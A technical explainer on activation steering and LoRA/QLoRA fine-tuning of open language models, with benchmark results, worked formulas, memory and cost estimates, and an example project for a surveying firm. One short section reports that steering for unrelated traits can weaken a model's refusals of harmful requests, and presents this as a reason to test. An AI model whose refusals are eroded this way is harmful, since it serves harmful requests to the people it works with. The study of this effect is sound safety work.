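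The strongest steering method, A-PSR, applies Heyman and Vandeputte's token-dependent steering at every layer. It raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the 9-billion-parameter model, with a composite degradation of 0.12, and by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with a composite degradation of 0.11. It beat prompting on the *AxBench* overall score. But any steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also had a higher composite degradation.

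The table shows changes from the unsteered 9-billion-parameter model on 50 concepts in English. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Method | Concept expression gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
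| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Vector from randomly divided examples | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Prompts also differ a lot. The fixed prompt contained an instruction to include the concept even where it made no sense, which probably explains why the responses became less relevant. The sparse autoencoder result doesn't settle the dispute over *AxBench*, because the concepts again came from the automatic labels.

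Two kinds of steering described earlier had almost no effect here. Feng and colleagues' method, which changes only a few numbers, changed concept expression by −0.01, and a method that rotates activations changed it by 0.03. They may suit other tasks better. Feng and colleagues had tested theirs on tasks that included answering yes-or-no questions, which is quite different from inserting an arbitrary topic.

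When a concept was expressed equally strongly, trained directions generally had fewer side effects than directions computed from averages or taken from a sparse autoencoder. Subtracting two averages involves no check on what the model will write, so it cannot correct a direction that spoils the text, as training can.

The composite gives all eleven side effects equal weight, which few users would do, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they concentrated the weights on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects may find a method that beats prompting on both those effects and concept expression.

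A language model assigns the concept, relevance and fluency scores. *AxBench* compared its scores with those of five people and found a correlation of 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 correlation among the people themselves. The model is therefore about as good a judge as another person, but people agree only moderately on these scores.

### Other languages and small training sets

To test whether a method still works in other languages, Yang and colleagues computed

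retention = average overall gain in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish / overall gain in English

On the 2-billion-parameter model, retention was 1.00 for prompting, 0.92 for LoRA and 0.46 for the difference of averages. The difference-of-averages vector still worked in the other languages, where it raised concept expression by 0.31 points, the same as in English. Its overall score fell because the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58.

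On the larger model the gap nearly closed, with retention of 0.95 for prompting, 0.94 for LoRA and 0.88 for the difference of averages. Because retention is a ratio, a weak method can also score well. Steering with a probe's weights had the highest retention on the larger model, 1.23, but gained only 0.21 in English.

Simple steering has an advantage over LoRA when examples are scarce. With 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, the difference of averages still gained 0.21 on the larger model, while LoRA gained only 0.09. A-PSR gained 0.91, and prompting, which needs no examples, gained 1.06.

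### Side effects across 67 behaviours

SteerScope shows how much steering damages a model's general abilities, but steering one trait can also change others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues measured how steering each of 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, affects the rest. They built vectors by subtracting averages for Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model reliably changed their intended behaviour.

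The researchers steered with each vector at five strengths, all weak enough to keep the text intact, on 96 prompts that ranged from coding questions to angry complaints. A language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the scores and computed

side effect = slope of the line × width of the range of strengths

If a score rises by 0.1 per unit of strength and the range is 4 units wide, the side effect is 0.4 points.

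Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, which is about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. On Gemma 3 4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for detection of harmful intent changed 9.

About 64% of the variation lay along a single axis from elaborate to terse answers, so a vector that makes a model show more initiative also tends to make it explain more and write less concisely. Differences in length alone accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects.

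Steering for one trait often affects a second trait differently than steering for the second affects the first. On Gemma 3 4B, steering for thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering for admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

These reversals rule out the common shortcut of comparing two steering vectors by cosine similarity and expecting similar vectors to have similar effects. The similarity of A to B always equals that of B to A, so it can't predict that one effect is positive and the other negative. The best of the similarity measures that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

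### Forecasting the side effects

Ong and colleagues could still predict many side effects without steering the model. Their forecast treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. The steered behaviour has a steering vector *v*, which shows what the user will add. The affected behaviour has a probe *r*, trained on ordinary answers to recognise it four or five layers later. Between these layers, the model transforms whatever the user adds. The researchers approximate this with a matrix *W*, fitted to predict the later activations from the earlier ones on unsteered text. The forecast is

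side effect ≈ (*W* *v*) · *r*

Suppose *v* is (1, 0), *W* turns it into (0.6, −0.8), and the probe for concise answers is (0.2, 0.9). The forecast is the dot product of the last two, 0.12 − 0.72 = −0.6, so steering should make answers less concise. Using *v* without applying *W* would give 0.2 and predict more concise answers. The forecast can change sign if the two behaviours are swapped, because that uses a different vector and a different probe.

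Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted would be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It needed between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, while measuring every effect took about 128,000 steered answers.

The forecast is worse at predicting how large the effects are. Some behaviours change under almost any steering, and knowing which ones predicts the largest effects better than the forecast does. The results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise well. Replacing *W* with the actual change in activations improved the forecast only slightly, so most of the remaining error comes from the probes.

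All of this depends on the judge's scores. A second judge model's scores agreed closely with these, but human raters gave the same ordering as the judge on only four of 15 main behaviours. The forecast is therefore most useful for choosing which behaviours to test first.

### Effects on refusals

Steering for an unrelated trait can weaken or strengthen a model's refusals, so they are worth testing separately. Ong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering for harmless compliance or a particular output style made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Steering can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so SteerScope counts both kinds of error.

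Neither a similarity check nor good results on other side effects can replace measuring how a steering vector affects refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this measured effect and a vector's similarity to a direction associated with refusal, although some users treat low similarity as a sign of safety. In SteerScope, the methods that best avoided unnecessary refusals were often not the best on other side effects.

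### Why a vector helps on some prompts and backfires on others

A vector that works on average can still fail on many prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steering often moved answers in the opposite direction to the one intended. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for the cause in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering had the intended effect on average, but 29% to 43% of the samples moved the wrong way.

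One cause is that the training examples give conflicting directions. Suppose three pairs of examples give the activation differences (3, 0), (3, 1) and (−3, 2). Their average, (1, 1), is the steering vector. Its dot products with the three differences are 3, 4 and −1, so on a prompt like those in the third pair, adding the vector moves the activation slightly away from the desired behaviour.

Braun measured this disagreement by the cosine similarity between each difference and the finished vector. Steering worked more reliably for behaviours with higher average similarity, and for those whose positive and negative examples overlapped less along the vector. A user can compute both figures from the recorded activations before steering anything. These findings are correlations from one older model, so the figures can help predict trouble but don't guarantee that a vector will work.

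Changing how the training examples are written doesn't make steering reliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of training prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual samples, and none was clearly best. They conclude that steering is unreliable when no single coherent direction represents the behaviour.

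A vector may also represent something other than its intended target. Tan and colleagues suspect that some vectors work only because of accidental features of the prompts.

Superposition provides another explanation. In the earlier example, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), a difference of (1, 0) can come from adding A or from removing both B and C, because −B − C is also (1, 0). The vector alone doesn't show which change produced it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proves that a general version of this ambiguity exists in any space with more concepts than dimensions. According to the paper, the same direction can have opposite effects on inputs that combine concepts differently.

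### What a steering vector shows about the model

Many different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output, so a vector that makes the model more honest may not be how the model represents honesty. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first of two numbers. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) then changes the output in exactly the same way, so the model's answers can't show which vector represents honesty, even though the cosine similarity of the two is only about 0.2.

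Different steering vectors can have much the same effect in real models too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models. Adding a component at right angles to a vector, or building the vector by another method, gave vectors with indistinguishable effects on behaviour. Braun's vectors for the same behaviour, built from different types of prompt, had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86 but worked about equally well. The non-identifiability tests covered only middle layers, and extra requirements, such as sparsity, might still single out one vector.

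A label based only on the texts that activate a feature may reflect quirks of the dataset. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the label has passed a causal test if raising the feature also makes the model write about the labelled topic. Such a result is good evidence of what happens when a user raises the feature, but weaker evidence of what the feature does in normal use, because strong steering produces activations that the model would rarely compute on its own.

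Showing that a steering vector is the model's own representation of a behaviour requires tests that stay closer to the model's normal operation than steering does. The vector's direction should track the behaviour in unsteered text, and patching or removing it should change the answer as expected. Someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour doesn't need to show this, because a vector can be useful without being the model's own representation.

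### When adjustable strength is worth having

One clear advantage of steering over prompting is that a user can set its strength on a continuous scale. In a prompt, the user can ask for a "slightly" or "very" cheerful summary, but can't control exactly how much those words change the output, and there may be no wording that produces a stronger effect.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) tested steering on summaries of chats, news and scientific papers, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For each property, such as sentiment or readability, the researchers built a steering vector from 100 pairs of examples. They scored sentiment from −1 to 1. With a neutral prompt, summaries by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged −0.08. A prompt asking for optimism raised the average to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79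 at a strength of 2.

Strong steering reduced output quality. Above a strength of about 2, models began to invent facts that fitted the target, such as happy events that were not in the article. At still higher strengths, they repeated a few related words. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. Steering only at tokens that fell short of the target reduced the damage but also weakened the effect.

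Steering gave more control than prompting on small models, but the two were about equal on large ones. Larger models tolerated steering better, but prompting improved even more with size because larger models follow instructions better. This dependence on size makes it hard to apply the benchmark results to current models. *AxBench* and SteerScope used Gemma 2 models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters, and Braun's reliability tests used Llama 2 from 2023. The summarisation study tested models with up to 70 billion parameters but no mixture-of-experts models.

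Combining steering with prompting gave the best results. With an encouraging or discouraging prompt, a steering strength of 0.5 was enough to move Gemma 3 12B's average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction. Without such a prompt, the same shift took a strength of about 1.5. Steering is therefore most useful for broad qualities such as tone or reading level, when a prompt has part of the desired effect and the user wants finer or stronger control. For a detailed instruction or a one-off request, a prompt is easier to write and less likely to damage the answer.

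## Fine-tuning a model on one's own hardware

Fine-tuning trains a released model further on new data, so the new behaviour lasts without a special prompt or hook. It takes more memory and time than steering, and usually more data, but one rented GPU is enough for a model with 8 billion parameters.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of the output the user wants. Each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, such as an inspector's notes and the report an expert wrote from them. The software gives the model the prompt and the answer and, at each token of the answer, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss for that token is

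loss = −ln *p*

In the earlier example with a three-word vocabulary, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 87%, "Lyon" 12% and "the" 2%. The loss is 0.14 if the training answer continues with "Paris" and 2.14 if it continues with "Lyon".

The software then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed. It starts with the scores of the vocabulary entries. For each entry the rate is its probability, minus 1 if it is the correct token. If "Lyon" is correct, the rates are 0.87 for "Paris", −0.88 for "Lyon" and 0.02 for "the", so the loss falls if the score of "Lyon" rises and the others fall. Working back from the last layer to the first, the software uses the chain rule of calculus to turn these rates into a rate for every weight in the model. This step is called backpropagation. Each weight then takes a small step against its rate:

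*w*(new) = *w* − η × gradient

The number η is the learning rate. If η is 0.001, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 becomes 0.4998.

In practice, the software averages the gradient over a batch of perhaps 16 examples before each step. It usually computes the loss only on the answer tokens, so the model learns to write reports rather than inspectors' notes. An epoch is one pass through all the examples.

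### Preference training and checkable rewards

Preference training needs comparisons instead of model answers. For each prompt, the user has two answers and a record of which one a person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict these preferences, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. It compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version:

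loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(*p*(better) / *p*₀(better)) − ln(*p*(worse) / *p*₀(worse))])

Here *p* and *p*₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the frozen copy give to a whole answer, and σ is the same function that probes use. The number β controls how far training moves the model from the copy. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the better answer twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63.

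Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward needs only problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known results or code with tests. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each problem several times and computes

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong answers. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

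The training dataset can be quite small. One experiment in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 500 school maths problems with eight answers each. A correct result earned 1 point, and putting the reasoning and answer in the right places earned another 0.1. But no program can check whether a report reads well, so a writing project usually relies on example answers or preferences instead.

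### The memory that full fine-tuning needs

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. It takes far more memory than running the model, because the software has to keep several numbers for each weight. Most users train with Adam, a method that adapts the step size to each weight. Adam keeps a running average *m* of the weight's gradient and a running average *v* of the squared gradient, and computes

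*w*(new) = *w* − η × *m* / (√*v* + a tiny constant)

A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by nearly η at each step. If the gradient keeps changing sign, *m* stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

A common set-up stores each weight and its gradient in 16 bits each, and Adam's two averages in 32 bits each. It also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weight, because small updates to a 16-bit weight would often be lost to rounding. That makes 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for 8 billion parameters, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. A 7-billion-parameter model would need 112 GB, consistent with the figure of over 100 GB in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026).

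Activations also take up memory. When a model only generates text, the software can discard most of them immediately, but in training, backpropagation uses them again. The memory they take up grows with the length of the examples and the number processed together. Users can reduce it by storing only some activations and recomputing the rest, which requires roughly one extra pass through the model.

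### How LoRA reduces the memory

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For each weight matrix *W*, the model uses

*W*′ = *W* + *sBA*

*B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* a short, wide one. The number of columns in *B*, which equals the number of rows in *A*, is the rank *r*. The scale factor *s* is usually α / *r*, where the user chooses α. (This α is unrelated to steering strength.)

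With rank 1 and a 3 by 3 matrix, *B* could be the column (2, 0, 1) and *A* the row (1, 3, 0). Their product *BA* has the rows (2, 6, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Six trained numbers can change all nine entries of the matrix, but every row of the change must be a multiple of *A*. A higher rank allows more varied changes.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as before.

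LoRA keeps the gradients, the precise copies and Adam's averages only for *A* and *B*, not for the frozen weights. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, count 43.6 million trained numbers for Qwen3 8B at rank 16. The table applies the 16-byte rule to that count.

| Stored in memory | Full fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16 bits | 16 GB | 16 GB (frozen) + 0.09 GB |
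| Gradients, 16 bits | 16 GB | 0.09 GB |
| Precise copies, 32 bits | 32 GB | 0.17 GB |
| Adam's average gradients | 32 GB | 0.17 GB |
| Adam's average squared gradients | 32 GB | 0.17 GB |
| Total before activations | 128 GB | 16.7 GB |

LoRA also needs about a third less computation than full fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning does three multiplications of similar size: one to compute the output, one to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and one to find the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA replaces the third with much smaller ones for *A* and *B*. This doesn't always save time. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) measured almost the same time per step for both methods on a machine with eight GPUs.

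The finished adapter (*A* and *B* for every matrix) takes 87 MB at 16 bits. The user can keep it as a separate file and switch between several adapters for one model, or add *sBA* to *W* once and get an ordinary model that runs as fast as the original.

### QLoRA

With LoRA, nearly all the remaining memory holds the frozen weights. QLoRA shrinks these by quantizing them to 4 bits and trains a 16-bit adapter on top. Whenever a layer runs, the software converts its weights back to 16 bits for the calculation, then discards the converted copy. The gradient passes through the frozen weights to reach the adapter but never changes them. QLoRA spaces the sixteen values a 4-bit weight can take more closely near zero, where most weights are, which reduces rounding errors.

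Dettmers and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and used it to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on a single GPU with 48 GB of memory. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of that model would need 1,040 GB, while its weights take up 32.5 GB at 4 bits each.

For an 8-billion-parameter model at rank 16, QLoRA needs about 4.7 GB of memory, not counting activations, so a gaming card with 12 or 16 GB is often enough. Repeatedly converting the rounded weights back to 16-bit slows training. The adapter is trained with the rounded weights, so a user who later attaches it to the 16-bit model should test that combination separately.

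### Rank and dataset size

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) is the best-known comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate in each case. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, LoRA learned as much per example as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss. Adapters with lower ranks matched full fine-tuning at first, then learned more slowly once they ran out of capacity.

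A rough calculation shows when that might happen. Thinking Machines cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorising text takes about 1 bit per token. At those rates, the rank-16 adapter for Qwen3 8B could hold about 87 million tokens of answers, while a set of 5,000 answers of 500 tokens each has only 2.5 million. The 2-bit figure comes from artificial data and very long training, so the adapter's capacity is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

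At the other extreme, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 20 billion tokens of programming and mathematics text, as well as on about 100,000 prompts with answers. Twenty billion tokens are more than 200 times what the adapter in this example could hold. LoRA falls behind on datasets of that size, so it is a poor choice for teaching a model a whole new body of knowledge.

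LoRA also did worse when Thinking Machines applied it only to the attention matrices, as many early users did. An attention-only adapter with 250 million trained parameters performed worse than one with 240 million on the feed-forward layers. On one dataset, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help.

Later tests were slightly less favourable to LoRA. O'Neill and colleagues at the model-hosting company Baseten compared it with full fine-tuning on four customers' tasks, using nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the differences were small, and LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. When language models scored how well the outputs performed the task, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better.

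That second check matters because Baseten's *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) found that small differences in loss can accompany large differences in performance. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and Thinking Machines sells LoRA training.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested different ranks on two of the tasks. Compared with rank 64, rank 8 raised the loss by 0.006 to 0.010, which lowers the typical probability of a correct token by at most about 1%. Rank 32 came within 0.003 of rank 64, and rank 128 improved on rank 64 by less than 0.001.

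New examples helped more than repeated passes. Training on 10,000 examples with fewer passes gave a loss 16% lower on average than training on 5,000 examples with more passes. After about two passes, the loss on unseen examples rose and the models often became worse at following general instructions.

### Learning rate

LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so reusing one method's rate for the other will give poor results. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about 10 times higher. O'Neill and colleagues found that it was about 33 times higher, at 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. Their runs lasted 625 steps at most, and Thinking Machines had noticed a higher ratio in short runs, so run length may explain part of the difference.

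A learning rate of 0.001 worked for LoRA at every model size that O'Neill and colleagues tested, but only with their other settings. They kept α at 32, so *s* shrank as the rank grew. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) instead set α to twice the rank, which kept *s* at 2. With Adam, the best learning rate for a maths dataset then fell from 0.001 at rank 2 to 0.00007 at rank 512. A user who copies someone else's learning rate should therefore also copy α and the rank.

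Some reported weaknesses of LoRA may come from a badly chosen learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. With learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. In a later search for better rates, LoRA gained 3.4 points and full fine-tuning gained 0.2. A badly chosen learning rate may also explain why some variants of LoRA seem better than the original. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that the variants it tested peaked at about the same score as plain LoRA once each had a suitable rate.

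### Reinforcement learning with LoRA

Reinforcement learning needs very little capacity because each answer gets a single score, which provides about one bit of information however long the answer is. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, so the model had at most about 320,000 bits to learn. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning, as the calculation suggests it should.

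High ranks can be harmful here. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3 8B on difficult maths problems and used one training recipe for every rank.

| Rank | Trained numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
| 16 | 43.6 million | 76.2% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |

High-rank adapters still failed when trained with larger batches. The failed adapters had concentrated their changes in a few directions despite their size. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse on related problems with the same model, but it chose the best learning rate for each rank. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combination of batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule. Both sets of results support starting with a low rank.

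The starting model matters more than the rank. With the same recipe, LoRA brought Llama 3.1 8B to 2.7% at best, probably because a model that almost never solves a problem receives almost no rewards to learn from.

### A project from start to finish

Suppose a firm of building surveyors wants a model to turn inspectors' notes into reports in its house style. The firm picks Qwen3 8B, one of the models O'Neill and colleagues tested their settings on.

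**Data.** The firm has 5,500 past jobs, each with notes of about 1,500 tokens and a report of about 500. It removes clients' names and any report its surveyors would no longer sign. This cleaning matters because an ordinary archive contains contradictions, and the model will learn those too. The datasets O'Neill and colleagues used were unusually consistent because a model had revised every answer until it passed the customer's own test.

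The firm sets aside 250 jobs for choosing settings and another 250 for a final test, which leaves 5,000 for training. All jobs on the same building go into the same group, because otherwise the model could do well on the test by repeating details of a building from the training data.

Before training, the firm gives the original model a careful prompt and a few sample reports, and runs it on some of the jobs kept for choosing settings. Its output may already be good enough. In the study by O'Neill and colleagues, fine-tuning greatly improved the judged scores on three tasks but barely changed them on the fourth, where the original models already did well.

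**Memory.** At rank 32 the adapter has 87.2 million parameters, which take up 1.4 GB together with the values Adam uses to update them. Adding the frozen weights brings the total to 17.4 GB before activations. A 24 GB card is enough if it processes one report at a time and adds up the gradients of 16 reports before each step. QLoRA reduces the total to 5.4 GB. The firm rents an 80 GB H100, which leaves plenty of room.

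**Time.** The firm trains for two epochs with α at 32 and a learning rate that starts near 0.001 and gradually falls. That is about 625 steps and 20 million tokens. For LoRA, the work is roughly

operations = 4 × parameters × tokens = 4 × 8 billion × 20 million = 6.4 × 10¹⁷

An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ such operations per second, but training programs typically reach only part of that speed. A run takes 1.8 hours at 10% of it and 36 minutes at 30%. Recomputing activations to save memory increases the time by up to 50%, so the longest run would take about 2.7 hours.

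**Cost.** In mid-October 2026, an H100 actually rented for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A run therefore costs about $2 to $9. Ten runs, to try several learning rates and recover from mistakes, cost less than $100. A workstation card with 96 GB is slower but cheaper, at about $1.46 an hour in mid-November, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. These prices change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 within six months. The surveyors' time for cleaning the data and reading the results will cost far more than the computing.

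**Evaluation.** The firm picks the run with the lowest loss on the first 250 held-out jobs. For each of the other 250, surveyors compare a report from the fine-tuned model with one from the original model using its best prompt, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the fine-tuned model's report in 150 cases, or 60%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. They also count invented and missed defects, because a report can read well and still be wrong. Finally, the firm repeats some tests unrelated to surveying to check whether fine-tuning has caused unwanted changes in behaviour.

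Training produces a 174 MB adapter file. The firm has sent its notes and reports only to the rented machine, and with a suitable graphics card in the office, it could have kept them in the building. The firm can use Hugging Face's free training library, whose guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, explains how to reproduce Thinking Machines' results.

### What hosted services take over

Instead of renting a GPU, the firm could send its examples to a hosted fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines offers one, Tinker, which trains LoRA adapters on Thinking Machines' own computers. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* explains that users write their own training program and choose the data and the loss, while Tinker divides the work among GPUs and recovers from crashes. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists a price of $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3 8B in November 2026, so the surveyors'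 run of 20 million tokens would cost $8.80, about the same as on a rented GPU.

Hosting matters more for models that few users could run on their own hardware. The same run on Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $640 at $32 per million tokens, and the firm would not have to obtain the GPUs.

In return, users give up some control. Their data goes to another company, and they can train only the models it offers. According to Sacra's investor profile *Thinking Machines*, Tinker's basic commands compute gradients, update the adapter, generate text and save the result. Work on activations therefore still has to happen elsewhere. Tinker can also withdraw models, as it did in June 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B and more than a dozen others. Users who downloaded their adapters can continue on their own hardware because the original weights are public.

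Customers who fine-tune a closed model have no such option. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations* states that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and that existing customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the base models.

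## Editing weights without training, and how weight changes relate to steering

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps. A user can also calculate a weight change directly, for instance to replace a single fact, or copy a weight change from another fine-tuned model. Some of these changes have exactly the same effect as a steering vector.

### From steering vectors to weight changes

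A weight matrix *W* turns an input *x* into *Wx*, and some layers then add a bias, which is a fixed list of numbers *b*. If a user steers the result by adding α*v* at every token, the layer's output becomes

*Wx* + *b* + α*v* = *Wx* + (*b* + α*v*)

The user can therefore add α*v* to the bias, remove the hook and get the same outputs. To steer the residual stream after a layer, the user changes the bias of the last matrix in the feed-forward part, whose output is added directly to the stream. Many open-weight models have no biases, so the user has to add one to the model's code. A bias adds the same vector at every token, so it can't reproduce steering that skips the prompt or acts only below a threshold.

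Other weight changes depend on the input. The simplest multiplies a column of numbers *v* by a row *u*ᵀ, which gives a matrix of rank one:

(*W* + *vu*ᵀ)*x* = *Wx* + (*u* · *x*)*v*

This adds the vector *v* with a strength of *u* · *x*. Suppose *v* makes text more formal and *u* is (1, 0, −1). If the inputs at three tokens are (3, 2, 1), (1, 5, 1) and (0, 1, 2), the strengths are 2, 0 and −2. The same weight change therefore makes the text more formal at the first token, has no effect at the second and makes it more casual at the third. Heyman and Vandeputte's token-dependent steering uses the same formula, except that its strength includes an offset and never falls below zero.

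A LoRA update of rank *r* is a sum of *r* such terms. If *b*₁ to *b*ᵣ are the columns of *B* and *a*₁ to *a*ᵣ are the rows of *A*, then

*BAx* = (*a*₁ · *x*)*b*₁ + … + (*a*ᵣ · *x*)*b*ᵣ

The rank-1 example in the fine-tuning section had *B* = (2, 0, 1) and *A* = (1, 3, 0). For the input (1, 1, 0), *A* · *x* is 4, so the update adds (8, 0, 4). A rank-16 adapter adds 16 vectors to the output of each adapted matrix, and the input determines how strongly each vector is added.

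### Where the equivalence stops

These identities are exact for the output of one matrix, but fine-tuning also changes matrices whose outputs go through further steps inside the layer. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out what happens in the gated feed-forward part that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

*m* = φ(*W*₁*h*) ⊙ (*W*₂*h*)

output = *W*₃*m*

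Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The derivation is first-order, so it ignores products of small changes. If the layer multiplies 3 by 2 and both numbers rise by 0.1, their product becomes 6.51 and the first-order estimate is 6.5. If both rise by 2, the product becomes 20 but the estimate is 16. The comparison therefore holds only for small changes.

Steering *h* by a small Δ*h* changes the two inner results by *W*₁Δ*h* and *W*₂Δ*h*. Fine-tuning changes them by (Δ*W*₁)*h* and (Δ*W*₂)*h*, and from there both kinds of change pass through the layer in the same way. Fine-tuning also adds a term, (Δ*W*₃)*m*, that steering before the layer does not produce, but adding a vector after the feed-forward part can reproduce it. The two methods are not strictly equivalent, because a single Δ*h* would have to reproduce both inner changes at once, and often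 no such Δ*h* exists.

Steering only the feed-forward output would still miss whatever fine-tuning changes in attention. In a small Llama model, the feed-forward output was 40% to 70% as large as the whole layer's output. Adila and colleagues therefore steer the residual stream after the whole layer. Their trained rule, in its simplest form, is *h*′ = *h* + *BAh*. At rank 8, this is equivalent to adding eight steering vectors whose strengths depend on the input.

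They applied the rule at every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of questions about common sense, mathematics and nested lists. Average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, although the method trained at most 0.04% as many parameters. It beat LoRA on the two smallest models. On Qwen3 4B, LoRA scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the steering rule scored 0.9 below. With one fixed vector per layer, which is a bias, the gap to full fine-tuning widened to between 1.7 and 4.7 points, and Qwen3 4B fell 11.8 points short on nested lists. Much of what fine-tuning achieves on such tasks seems to depend on treating different inputs differently.

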